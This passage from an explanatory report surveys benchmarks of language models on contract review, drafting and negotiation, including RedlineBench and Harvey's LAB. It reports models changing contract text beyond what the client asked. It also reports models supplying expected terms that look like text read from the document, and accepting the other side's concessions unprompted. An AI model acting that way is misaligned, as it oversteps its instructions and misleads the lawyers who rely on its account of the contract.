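If models fall back on common terms, as Yadav and Gurugubelli suspect, they should do worst on contracts with unusual ones. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), two law professors, provide some evidence in *Generative Gap Filling*. They removed a clause from real contracts and asked people and models to work out its effect from the rest of the document. In one case, a talent agency arranged a concert for a rapper, who then cancelled because of an injury. The missing clause entitled the agency to its commission anyway, unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. The people and models chose among four answers on whether the agency would be paid.

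Across three such contracts, six models chose correctly 88% of the time and 48 lawyers 59%. Guessing would have given 25%. Arbel and Hoffman then tested the models on 119 recent contracts from SEC filings, and the models were right 87% of the time.

This test measures how well models predict a contract's contents, which they don't need to do when they have the whole contract. The results therefore show what models predict a contract will contain, not how often they misread one. A model could use such predictions to fill the gap when a page or schedule is missing or a scan is illegible, and its answer would look the same as one taken from the text.

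The models' success depended heavily on how standard the document was.

| Kind of contract or term | Hidden terms recovered |
|---|---|
| Promissory notes | 98% |
| Securities and subscription agreements | 96% |
| Credit facilities | 95% |
| Employment agreements | 76% |
| Registration rights (a shareholder's right to have shares registered for public sale) | 67% |
| Indemnities | 61% |

Arbel and Hoffman also had a model sort the hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual market or legal rule. The six models recovered 93.6% of the usual terms but only 59.8% of the unusual ones. Since experts might disagree about what is usual, Arbel and Hoffman treat the split as suggestive. All six models failed on the same five contracts, and each of the five hidden clauses reversed a conventional rule. One clause let a licensee sublicense its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent.

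The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Fifteen contracts accounted for about 75% of the errors, and on two of the five contracts that all six models missed, they all chose the same wrong answer. Agreement between two models from different companies is therefore a weaker check than a firm might assume, because they may share the same expectation without having read the contract correctly.

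In another of the original three contracts, a tea company had to buy all its bottles from one manufacturer, which made extra bottles after the tea company sent it a forecast. The hidden clause required the tea company to pay for them. Most of the lawyers who got this wrong answered that only a signed purchase order could create a debt, which is a sensible and common arrangement. The models got the first question right in 84 runs but missed the follow-up question, on the price, in all of them. In 81 of those runs, they chose the price stated in the first section of the contract, but the hidden clause allowed the manufacturer to charge either the current market price or the cost of raw materials plus storage.

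Arbel and Hoffman also asked the models the same questions without giving them the contracts. The models were still right 68% of the time, and for the bottles and a lawyer's fee agreement, they did at least as well as with the contract. Accuracy fell to little better than guessing only in the concert case. So a correct answer about a standard contract is weak evidence that a system has read it. A question about an unusual term is a better test, and such terms are often the ones a buyer most needs to know about, because someone bargained for them.

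### Contradictions inside a contract

Before a long agreement is signed, lawyers "scrub" it for drafting errors, checking that it uses its defined terms consistently, that references lead to the right sections and that no two provisions conflict. The work is tedious and requires close attention to a long text, so it seems well suited to a language model.

*ContractScrub*, a 2026 benchmark, tests how well models find errors that experienced lawyers deliberately included in contracts they wrote. Only one of the leading models tested found more than 60% of the errors (a recall above 0.60), averaged over the categories of error. The same models scored well on general tests of skills that proofreading a contract seems to need, such as reasoning over long documents. Stronger models have come out since, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that summarizes a contract well can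 also proofread it.

A contradiction can be hard to see because neither provision is wrong on its own. One section might require a supplier to keep data for five years, while another, forty pages later, requires the supplier to delete it within two. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) calls this a "cross-section defect". These defects are easier to miss when a system divides a long contract among several agents, since one may read the first section and another the second. The study plants sixteen of them in four long documents, including a fund prospectus and a software licence, and uses clean copies of the documents to count false alarms.

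False alarms are a particular problem in contracts, which contain many provisions that appear to conflict but don't. For example, a confidentiality clause may forbid all disclosure, and the next clause may permit disclosure to a court. People who tried *ContraVis* (2026), a tool for reviewing contradictions, found its explanations useful, but according to the evaluation, it must get better at telling real contradictions from exceptions and limits on scope.

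Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, tested detection on a much larger scale. They used a model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to plant flaws in contracts from CUAD and from ContractNLI, a collection mainly of confidentiality agreements, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts. Some changes conflicted with another part of the same contract and others with the law. In one example, the original contract said a supplier "shall deliver" goods to a specification, while the altered version required it only to "make every effort" to do so. Three language-technology researchers reviewed a quarter of the planted flaws and accepted 98.6% of them. A lawyer approved the categories of flaw but did not review the flaws themselves.

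Four models, all small or now outdated, first had to classify a mix of altered and original contracts by whether they contained any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the altered CUAD contracts, but it flagged the originals about as often, and only about 49% of its flags were correct. Flagging every contract would have worked no worse. Some of its flags on the originals may have been justified, since these are real commercial contracts and probably contain flaws of their own. GPT-4o mini did worse than chance.

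When the models had to explain a flaw, model judges gave their explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but usually between 1.5 and 2.5 for completeness. When the flaw broke a law, the best model identified the right law less than 14% of the time. Lawyers should therefore be careful not to assume that a system has understood a problem because it explains it clearly.

Some models had particular trouble detecting flaws that consist of missing text. On confidentiality agreements from which the researchers had removed something the law required, Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 0.09 and GPT-4o mini 0.32. Such gaps can be expensive. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which the contract had no waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits) and the contractor became liable for $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee.

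More recent open models still have trouble with contradictions. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) tested ten of them on 123 confidentiality agreements, using the same 17 statements for each. A statement might be that the recipient may share the information with its employees. The model had to decide whether the agreement supported the statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The best model, Gemma 4 26B, was right 81.2% of the time. Its F1 was 0.81 for supported statements but only 0.44 for contradicted ones, though the second score is less stable because the collection has few contradictions.

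Baratov and colleagues also checked whether the models assigned a lower probability to their answers when they were wrong. If so, a firm could send only the low-probability answers to a lawyer. For most of the models, including Gemma 4 26B, the probability did not reliably indicate which answers were wrong.

### The errors side by side

These figures come from different tests and are not comparable with one another.

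| Error | Where measured | How large | Why it matters in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a clause that is present | Yadav and Gurugubelli; *ContractEval* | 4.5–18% of present clauses for four models; wrong "no related clause" answers for 1–7% with proprietary models and up to 31% with open ones | A buyer learns after closing that a major customer can leave |
| Reporting a clause that is absent | Yadav and Gurugubelli | 8–19% of absent clauses | A client counts on a liability cap that doesn't exist |
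| Getting the content of a clause wrong | Yadav and Gurugubelli | 51–57% of clauses found, under strict grading that probably overstates the rate | A lost exception or date changes who pays |
| Expecting the usual term | Arbel and Hoffman | About 40% wrong on unusual hidden terms, in a test of prediction | The unusual term may be the one that affects the price |
| Missing slips in defined terms, references and wording | *ContractScrub* | All but one model missed at least 40% | A wrong reference can attach an exception to the wrong duty |
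| Flagging sound contracts as flawed | Roy Choudhury and colleagues | About half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's flags on CUAD contracts | Lawyers must reread nearly everything, or start ignoring the flags |
| Missing risks in a clause | *XLaw-JP-27B* | Claude Opus 5.5 missed 52% of checklist points | The client accepts a term that it would have negotiated |

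## Errors in drafting and negotiating contracts

A lawyer can check a system's report that a contract caps the supplier's liability at $1 million by reading the contract, but there is no original to compare with a cap that the system drafted. Even if the clause contains no false statement, it may not protect the client, a court may refuse to enforce it, or the other side may reject it, so the lawyer has to assess all three.

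*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) includes a clause written by GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, that limits a provider's liability to the fees paid under the agreement. The clause reads well, but it lacks the carve-outs that large customers usually insist on, for fraud, breach of confidentiality and infringement of intellectual property. If a customer had paid $200,000 in fees and the provider leaked the customer's trade secrets, causing losses of $5 million, the customer could recover at most $200,000.

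A clause can also be so one-sided that a court won't enforce it, such as one that makes a consumer give up all legal claims forever. In a negotiation, a system can write sound wording for a concession the client never wanted to make.

### Grading by the worst defect

Narayanan and Singh had four small models write clauses of 22 types for contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. Each prompt targeted one of 34 kinds of failure. Three model judges then scored every clause on nine qualities, including legal soundness, completeness, risk allocation and formal drafting. Scores ran from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or almost certain to end in litigation). A clause's overall score was its worst score on any of the nine qualities, a rule they call the Max Severity Principle.

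The liability cap shows why a clause's score is its worst rating and not its average. Suppose the judges give the cap a 4 for completeness, a 4 for risk allocation and a 1 on the other seven criteria, where higher ratings are worse. Its average is (7 × 1 + 2 × 4)/9, or 1.67, which is better than "generally safe". A clause that is slightly clumsy in every respect but has no serious defect might score 2 throughout. Averaging would rank that clause below the cap, even though the cap lets the customer recover only 4% of its losses. Scoring by the worst defect gives the clumsy clause a 2 and the cap a 4.

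| Overall score | Meaning | Share of clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ready to use | 23.9% |
| 2 | Generally safe | 16.8% |
| 3 | Ambiguous or risk-prone | 36.3% |
| 4 | Problematic or potentially unenforceable | 22.9% |
| 5 | Highly dangerous or litigious | Under 0.1% |

The paper gives the number of clauses as both 8,956 and 8,869, and the shares above match the lower count. GPT-5.4 Nano did best, with the lowest share of clauses scoring 4 or 5, at 12.8%. The shares for the other three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, were between 25.5% and 27.9%.

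Consumer contracts were the hardest. The models tended to overreach on the company's behalf, with broad disclaimers and one-sided rights to change the terms. In contracts between businesses, the worst clauses dealt with intellectual property, indemnities, liability caps, outages and termination. Some clauses were empty. For example, Qwen wrote that disputes "shall be resolved appropriately between the parties" without naming a governing law, court or procedure.

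The 23% comes from four small, cheap models and prompts aimed at known weak points, so it is not a rate to expect from a leading model on ordinary work. The study didn't apply the law of any one country, which makes "potentially unenforceable" a loose category. Its judges were fairly weak models, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also among the models under test. People reviewed about 10% of the outputs, but Narayanan and Singh leave a study of agreement between graders to future work.

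That gap matters more here than it would with an average, because one mistaken score can decide the result. Suppose a judge wrongly gave a sound clause a 4 on each of the nine qualities 3% of the time, independently. Then 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24%, of sound clauses would receive an overall 4. A judge's real mistakes would probably overlap, making the effect smaller. Still, the rule works best when a lawyer confirms the defect that produced the bad score.

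### Changing more than the client asked

Models do much better when someone has already decided what the contract should contain. In the Japanese tests reported in *XLaw-JP-27B*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 97.8% at writing a whole contract from a term sheet, which is a list of the agreed terms. It covered less than half of the checklist points when it had to find the risks in a clause proposed by the other side. Opus graded its own work, and the drafting score is based on only six contracts. But the smaller open models also did much better at drafting, scoring 69% to 83%, compared with 17% to 27% on review.

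Drafting was less reliable in a 2025 test with more varied tasks. According to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 13 AI tools 30 drafting tasks. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a reliable first draft on 22 of them (73.3%).

Much legal drafting consists of changing an existing contract, and models often change too much. *LegalRikai* (Fujita, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on revising the same set of Japanese contracts under two kinds of instruction. Some instructions were specific, such as allowing subcontracting only with the client's prior written consent. Others were open-ended, such as making the subcontracting clause more favourable to the client, or deleting it if that was better. In a separate task, the models received a contract and an amended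 law, and had to find and rewrite the clauses that the amendment affected. Each task had 25 examples, and two legal professionals graded every result, checking among other things whether the model had made unnecessary changes.

| Results with no unnecessary change | Specific instruction | Open-ended instruction | Update to a new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 22% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 40% | 44% |
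| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96% | 56% | 20% |

Every model made more unnecessary changes when the instruction left it something to decide. Updating contracts to reflect new laws also tended to damage their structure, such as numbering and cross-references. Only 36% to 40% of these updates kept the structure consistent, compared with 80% to 100% in the other two tasks. The updates involved longer contracts and about 27,000 characters of legislation, which may be part of the reason.

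A lawyer has to read an unnecessary change, even one that looks like an improvement, and decide whether it affects anything else. The other side may also take it as a reason to reopen a point that both had considered settled. The wording of the request therefore matters as much as the choice of model. A lawyer who already knows what the clause should provide will get a cleaner draft by stating it than by asking for a "more favourable" version.

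Finding a bad clause and repairing it are also separate skills. *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas, 2026) tested models on employers' standard terms, which German law regulates closely. The models had to decide whether each clause was valid, then repair the invalid ones with as few changes as possible. Four models that reason before answering (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2) made better repairs than GPT-4.1, which does not, but were less precise at finding the invalid clauses.

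A companion paper, Wardas's *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* (2026), offers an explanation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less accurate at judging clauses as their reasoning effort increased, because they read ambiguous terms too critically. GPT-4.1 had the best F1 score, but at 0.60 it was far from dependable.

GPT-5 changed clauses far more than Claude Opus 4.1 or DeepSeek did, and its repairs were about as sound legally. In the Japanese results, too, GPT-5 made the most unnecessary changes under both kinds of instruction. Wardas recommends using different models to spot invalid clauses and to fix them. These models are now old, but testing the two steps separately still seems like good advice, since a model that is good at spotting invalid clauses could be poor at fixing them.

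### Negotiating over several rounds

Crosby and micro1 released RedlineBench, a test of contract negotiation, in June 2026. Crosby is a New York law firm that uses AI to handle contracts for fixed fees, and micro1 is a data company. The test simulates three deals in which a startup called AgentCo sells AI software for human resources to a much larger company. One negotiation starts from the customer's standard contract and another from AgentCo's. The third deal is about ten times as large, and AgentCo's instructions describe it as one the company must win. The customer has sent a services agreement that doesn't suit software, so AgentCo has to adapt it without putting the deal at risk by changing too much.

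In each negotiation, the two sides alternated over four turns. Several lawyers worked through each deal independently, marked up the contract and wrote criteria based on the decisions they considered most important. At each turn, a model received the contract with the lawyers' earlier changes, its side's playbook and a description of the deal. It returned a redline, which a panel of three model judges graded against the criteria.

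| | Criteria passed overall | First turn | Later turns | "Deal-closing" criteria | Average length of an edit, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 55–59% | 84.4% | 510 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 22.6% | 54–59% | 83.2% | 318 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% | 51–56% | 82.5% | 518 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% | 50–59% | 86.2% | 464 |
| Lawyers | | | | | 101 |

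Claude Fable 5's figures come from one run because the testers lost access to it, while the other models' figures are averages of three runs. The test covered only three deals, all for software, so the differences between the models' overall scores are too small to guide a purchase.

The low scores on the first turn are more informative because the model starts with a clean contract and must decide for itself which terms to contest. On later turns, it can see from the other side's edits where the disputes are. Models showed the same weakness in the Japanese tests, where they were much better at carrying out decisions than making them.

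Although negotiation is partly a matter of taste, the models' low scores may reflect more than a failure to match particular lawyers' preferences. The lawyers agreed with one another most on the opening turn, where the models did worst. On the criteria with the strongest agreement, the models' scores fell to between 30% and 40%.

micro1 doesn't report how lawyers score when graded on other lawyers' criteria, so a buyer can't judge from a score of 50% how far a model falls short of a competent human. Lawyers outperformed AI tools at redlining in Vals AI's February 2025 comparison, but that comparison tested older systems. Crosby sells contract work that combines AI with its own lawyers, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that models still need lawyers.

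### Accepting the other side's changes

Some of the RedlineBench criteria require the model to accept a change made by the other side, and others require it to push back. Although the models had their own side's playbook, they passed 80% to 99% of the criteria for accepting and only 6% to 50% of those for rejecting. The gap was widest in the must-win deal, where the instructions encouraged agreement, but it was also large in the other two deals, where the instructions did not. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest, and on the second turn of the must-win deal it passed 98% of the criteria for accepting and 6.6% of those for rejecting.

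This bias explains the high scores for "deal-closing", which otherwise look like the models' great strength. Models often meet these criteria by accepting a reasonable change instead of prolonging the negotiation. Suppose eight out of ten such criteria reward accepting and two reward rejecting. A system that accepted everything without reading it would score 80%. Opus's pass rates from that second turn would give a score of 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 6.6%, or 79.7%. If the criteria were split evenly, the same pass rates would give 52.3%.

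The mix of criteria can affect a deal-closing score more than the model's judgement does. Opus had the highest deal-closing score and the strongest bias towards acceptance, and micro1 warns against treating that score as evidence of general skill at closing deals. About one criterion in seven is in the deal-closing category, so this effect probably raises the overall scores a little too.

Models in the German tests had the opposite tendency and were too critical of ambiguous clauses. Those tests used older models and a different task, but the contrast is a reason not to describe a model as "cautious" or "lenient" in general. A model that flags too much when asked to find invalid terms may still accept such terms when the other side proposes them.

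Unwanted concessions are also easy to overlook. When someone accepts a tracked change in Word, its markup disappears. A lawyer who looks only at the remaining redlines won't see what the system gave away. To find it, the lawyer has to compare the new version with the one the client last approved.

Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) reports Crosby's further finding that human lawyers were better at finding new routes to agreement, while AI tools tended to get stuck on their initial positions. This seems to conflict with the acceptance bias, but both would follow if models mostly choose between the two versions they are given. A lawyer might instead offer a higher liability cap in return for a longer contract.

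### Large edits

The lawyers also made much smaller edits, averaging 101 characters, compared with 318 to 518 for the models. They made about three edits in each paragraph they changed, while the models usually made one. Multiplying the number of edits by their average length gives about 3,000 characters of changes per document for the lawyers and between 5,000 and 14,000 for the models. GPT-5.5 changed the most text, with 81% of its edits affecting at least 30% of a paragraph, compared with 51% for the lawyers.

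Suppose a client wants a liability cap raised from 12 months' fees to 24. A lawyer would change one number, and the other side could see the request at a glance. If a model instead replaces the whole paragraph, the other side has to compare the two versions word by word in case something else has changed. That takes time, and the larger edit can make a modest request look aggressive. micro1 suspects that large edits are linked to the models' trouble with priorities, but says this needs more research.

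Newer models may edit more carefully. Fable 5 came closest to the lawyers, but its edits were still about three times as long as theirs. The figures on edits are the most reliable results in RedlineBench because they come directly from the Word files, without a model judge, and length is much easier to measure than commercial judgement.

### Knowing when to ask

A negotiator also has to recognize decisions that someone else must make. In one contracting task that Grupen and colleagues describe, the other side returns a heavily negotiated services agreement with new demands, including a 50% fee for early termination, a right to end the contract after a single month of poor service, and a change of governing law to Delaware. The agent has the earlier versions, emails that record past concessions, and a playbook that sets the limits of its authority.

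The agent must accept the general caps on indemnities, because the parties have already converged on them, and keep negotiating the credits payable for poor service. It must reject the one-month termination right and refer the question of governing law to a person. It must also produce a new redline for the other side and a private list of open issues for its own side. A system that accepted every change or contested every change would fail this task.

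Harvey published these tasks without scores. It has also trained its own model, starting from the open model Kimi K3, on long legal tasks with the same structure as those in its benchmark, each beginning with an instruction written as a request from a partner. A high score for this model on the benchmark would therefore be weaker evidence of how well it handles other kinds of contract work.

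## Reading a score: requirements met and tasks completed

Harvey's contracting tasks extend the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) of May 2026. Harvey published these tasks without scores, but several companies have tested models on the original benchmark. In one test in November, the best model met 96.3% of the requirements and completed 27.1% of the tasks. Both describe the same work, and a vendor or sceptic can quote whichever suits their case, so a buyer needs to know how the two figures relate.

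### How the benchmark works

The first version of LAB has 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. Grupen and colleagues wrote the tasks by splitting real client matters into separate assignments. Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance, and the rubrics contain more than 75,000 criteria in all. Each criterion is pass or fail and covers one small point, such as a fact, a deadline, a dollar amount, a recommendation or a formatting choice. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) ran ten combinations of model and software on every public task. They counted a median of 57 criteria per task, ranging from 23 to 194, and a median of seven source documents.

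The task on the purchase of Crestview Software Solutions has a rubric of 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. Each issue has between four and nine criteria on the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. One simple criterion requires the memo to report that the Pinnacle licence stops being exclusive after a change of control. Others require the agent to add up the financial exposure, put all the required consents and waivers on one timeline, and reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently. A similar public task, *Analyze Change of Control Provisions Across Target's Material Contracts*, supplies 19 documents and a one-sentence instruction.

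A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks completed, and the criterion pass rate is the share of individual criteria met. If an agent overlooks one of the nine Crestview issues, and that issue has six criteria, it meets 51 of 57 criteria (89%) but gets no credit for the task. An agent that handles all nine issues but gets one dollar amount wrong meets 98% of the criteria and also gets no credit.

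### Results since May 2026

*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports how models performed on tasks that Harvey keeps private. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 7.1% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 5.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 4.2%, GPT-5.5 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.8%. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI have since run newer models on the private set, which has 120 tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that 13 of 28 models still completed no task in July. The November figures come from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), and the most recent from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*.

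| Date | Tester | Best model | Criteria met | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Harvey | Claude Opus 4.7 | Not given | 7.1% |
| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% |
| November 2026 | Vals AI | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Early December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, new version | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% |

The table shows only a rough trend, because the test set-ups differ and Harvey, before the last two tests, removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet. The December figure is lower partly because Artificial Analysis now gives no credit for work that contains a serious false statement, even if it meets every criterion.

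Most of these tasks involve a handful of documents, but a large purchase can involve far more. Geng and Liu found that the share of criteria met fell as the source documents grew longer. In August 2026, Harvey reported results on LAB Diligence, a version in which a task can contain up to 80 million tokens (words or parts of words). No standard model or agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria. A model that Harvey and a partner trained to split the reading among several agents reached 60.1%. A buyer planning to use an agent on a full data room should therefore not expect a score near 96%.

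### From criteria to whole tasks

A task passes only if nothing in it fails, and each task has many points that can fail. The public tasks have about 60 criteria on average. If an agent met each criterion 96.3% of the time, and a failure on one had no connection with a failure on another, its chance of meeting all 60 would be 0.963 multiplied by itself 60 times:

0.963⁶⁰ ≈ 0.10

So the expected all-pass rate would be about 10%. The same calculation for other criterion pass rates shows how quickly the two figures separate.

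| Criteria met | Tasks completed, if failures were independent | Average failed criteria per task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 6 |
| 95% | 4.6% | 3 |
| 96.3% | 10% | 2.2 |
| 98% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 99% | 55% | 0.6 |
| 99.9% | 94% | 0.06 |

Raising the share of requirements met from 98% to 99% halves the number of missed requirements and nearly doubles the number of completed tasks. A product advertised as having "over 90% accuracy" on this kind of test could still almost never complete a task.

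Gemini 4 Argon completed 27% of the tasks, more than twice what the calculation predicts, so its failures must cluster in some tasks. Some clustering is inevitable under the rubrics, because an agent that never opens the Pinnacle contract will fail every criterion that depends on it. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If the agent met 99% of criteria on half the tasks and 93.6% on the other half, it would still average 96.3%, but it would complete 55% of the easier tasks and 2% of the harder ones, or 28% overall. That is close to the real result, though many other mixtures would fit equally well.

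Differences in rubric length also explain part of the gap. An agent that meets each criterion 96.3% of the time would complete 42% of tasks with 23 criteria and almost none with 194. Mixing tasks with short and long rubrics raises the overall rate above the 10% expected if every task had 60 criteria.

Rubric length alone doesn't explain how many tasks a system completes. Geng and Liu ran a weaker system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running agents. It met 82.8% of the criteria and completed 148 of 1,251 tasks, or 11.8%. If its failures had been independent of one another, it would have completed about one task in 80,000, and it would have passed even the shortest rubric only 1.3% of the time. The system must have done some tasks almost perfectly and others badly.

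The clustering is good news for a lawyer because some tasks meet every criterion. But at 96.3%, the average task has about two failed criteria (60 × 0.037 = 2.2). Since 27% of the tasks have none, the rest have about three each, and the score doesn't show which tasks have failures. These figures assume that the private tasks have rubrics about as long as the public ones. If the private rubrics averaged 50 criteria instead, independent failures would give an all-pass rate of 15%, and the average task would have 1.9 failed criteria.

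### How far to trust a ranking

A test with 120 tasks gives only a rough all-pass rate. For Gemini 4 Argon, the standard error, which is the square-root part of the interval formula given earlier, is

√(0.271 × 0.729 / 120) ≈ 0.041

or about four percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 19% to 35%. (The score averages the verdicts of two model judges, so the formula is approximate.)

Comparing two models combines the uncertainty in both scores. If the results are treated as separate samples, a model near the top of the list has to trail Gemini 4 Argon by about ten points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the gap. The ten models ranked just below Gemini 4 Argon, with scores from 25.0% down to 17.5%, trail by less than that. Luck probably also contributed to the highest of the 44 scores.

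This matters when buying a model because prices differ. Muse Ember, in second place with 25.0%, cost $0.12 per task and took six minutes, while Gemini 4 Argon cost $10.55 and took 29 minutes. The two-point difference does not justify paying almost 90 times as much.

Because every model does the same tasks, a better way to compare two models is to count the tasks that only the first passes and the tasks that only the second passes, then check whether the imbalance is larger than chance would produce. Vals AI did this for its Legal Research Bench, in a paper covering 13 models and 413 questions. Only two of the twelve pairs of adjacent models in the ranking differed by more than chance, and Vals AI concluded that the results support "tiers rather than a strict ordering". LAB's private set is less than a third the size of Vals AI's.

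Scores for a single practice area are even weaker evidence, because the private set has only five tasks in each area. A model that could complete 27% of all possible merger tasks would fail all five about one time in five (0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21). In May, Grupen and colleagues divided the practice areas into three groups, found that a different model led each, and advised firms to use several models. Firms may well benefit from using several, but the best model had completed only 7.1% of the tasks overall, so a lead in one group could come from one or two tasks.

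Within a practice area, criterion pass rates are steadier than task completion rates because each task has dozens of criteria. In the Vals AI results, the average model met 94.8% of the criteria in corporate mergers and acquisitions, tied with intellectual property for the highest. But models completed the largest share of tasks in energy (30.5%) and data privacy (22.5%). An agent can evidently do most of a merger memo well and still regularly leave something out.

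### What each rate is good for

The criterion pass rate is useful when a lawyer will rework the draft. The share of criteria missed, multiplied by the number of criteria in the rubric, shows roughly how many points the lawyer will have to add or correct, about two per task for the best model. The rate doesn't measure how long it takes to find those points, which may be most of the work.

The all-pass rate suits work that someone will use as delivered, such as a summary that goes straight to a client or a table that feeds into an automated process. At an all-pass rate of 27%, nearly three in four deliverables would go out with something wrong or missing.

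Like miss rates and false alarm rates, the rates of requirements met and tasks completed don't measure how serious a failure is. Failing to report that the Pinnacle licence loses its exclusivity counts as one failed criterion, and so does a formatting mistake. Both rates also cover only what the rubric includes. If a memo meets all 57 criteria but adds a consent requirement that appears in none of the contracts, the rubric may have no criterion that covers the error.

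Artificial Analysis reports that, in Harvey's studies with legal professionals, such false statements strongly influenced which work lawyers preferred. It worked with Harvey to add a test that compares each deliverable with the task's documents and counts "material" hallucinations, those that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

| System | Criteria met | Tasks completed with no material hallucination | Material hallucinations per task |
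|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% | 0.03 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 8.9% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, medium effort | 90.5% | 8.1% | 0.03 |

Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, had the highest criterion pass rate of the 15 leading entries, but a typical memo from it would contain one or two seriously misleading statements. GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort completed about as many tasks. On a task with 60 criteria, it would miss about six, compared with two or three for Muse Spark, but it would make a material false statement only about once in 33 tasks.

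A lawyer who will check every statement against the contracts may prefer Muse Spark's fuller draft, but a lawyer who reads only the memo is probably safer with GPT-6.2 Astra's.

### Whether all-pass is too strict

Grupen and colleagues defend the standard using the example of a deal report that finds eight of ten risks. They consider the report materially incomplete rather than 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the price or come to light after closing. Geng and Liu agree that a memo that omits a material deadline is unfinished, however good the rest is.

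Critics can reply that many criteria are minor and that partners expect to correct a junior lawyer's draft. One way to test this is to look at what the failed criteria were about. Geng and Liu sorted the criteria that GPT-5.5 failed when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software, which were 20.2% of the total.

| Kind of failure | Share of all criteria |
|---|---|
| Missing facts, people or companies | 4.7% |
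| Numbers and dates | 3.3% |
| Use of legal rules | 2.0% |
| Form of the deliverable | 1.7% |
| Gaps in coverage | 1.2% |
| Other named kinds | 2.3% |
| Not classified | 5.0% |

Formatting errors account for less than a tenth of the failures, while missing facts and wrong or missing numbers and dates account for about 40%. The failures were sorted automatically from the model judge's explanations, and a quarter fitted no category. Still, the results give little support to the idea that agents fail mostly on formatting.

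Legal Research Bench offers a second test because its lawyers weighted each criterion from one to three, with three for the central legal conclusions. Averaged over the 13 models, 27% of answers were fully right. Another 29.5% missed at least one criterion of the highest weight, about 41% of all failures, and 4.3% met every criterion but cited a source that failed verification. The remaining 39% or so got the central conclusions right but missed at least one less important criterion. Vals AI points out that these lesser criteria often require a particular statute or leading case, so the answers were not necessarily ready to use. But many of them would have saved a lawyer a good deal of time, and the all-pass rate counts them the same as answers that got the law wrong.

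A stronger objection is that the all-pass rate depends on how many criteria the rubric's author split the work into. Adding a criterion can lower the rate but can't raise it. On Legal Research Bench, models passed 41.8% of the questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% of those with thirteen or more. Some of the questions with more criteria may have been harder, but a buyer can't compare all-pass rates from two tests without knowing how long their rubrics are. Human lawyers also haven't been tested on LAB in a controlled run, so nobody knows how often a good associate would meet all 57 criteria.

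Harvey didn't rely on all-pass alone when it trained its Tenet model. The reward combined the share of criteria met, the number of legal issues fully dealt with and a bonus for a perfect score. Counting issues would also give buyers a useful middle measure, since "eight of nine issues handled" is closer to how a partner would judge the Crestview memo than either 51 of 57 criteria met or an all-pass score of zero. Artificial Analysis publishes another middle measure, near-pass rates, which are the shares of tasks in which the work missed at most one or at most two criteria.

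Any weakness in the rubrics affects both measures. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) notes that the tasks reflect choices about what good legal work looks like, made by Harvey, which sells legal AI, and its research partners. Writing for Thomson Reuters, a competitor, Alexander (2026) argues in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* that pass-or-fail criteria can be too lenient because they can hide failures. Two memos may both pass for mentioning the right legal test, though only one applies it to the facts. LAB's more demanding criteria, such as reconciling conflicting definitions, partly address this, but a rubric can't list every way to do the analysis badly.

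The all-pass rate therefore understates how useful a draft is, but the evidence doesn't support dismissing failures as near misses, because a large share of the failed drafts omit something a client would want to know.

### What agents did in successful runs

Grupen and colleagues also examined the order in which agents read, searched, wrote and checked, and compared the all-pass rates of runs that followed certain patterns with those of runs that did not.

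| Behaviour | Associated change in all-pass rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Checking the draft, then revising it | +1.5 |
| Checking the draft after writing it | +0.8 |
| Reading more than 90% of the documents before drafting | +0.4 |
| Searching the documents for particular facts | +0.3 |
| Making five or more tool calls at once | −0.5 |
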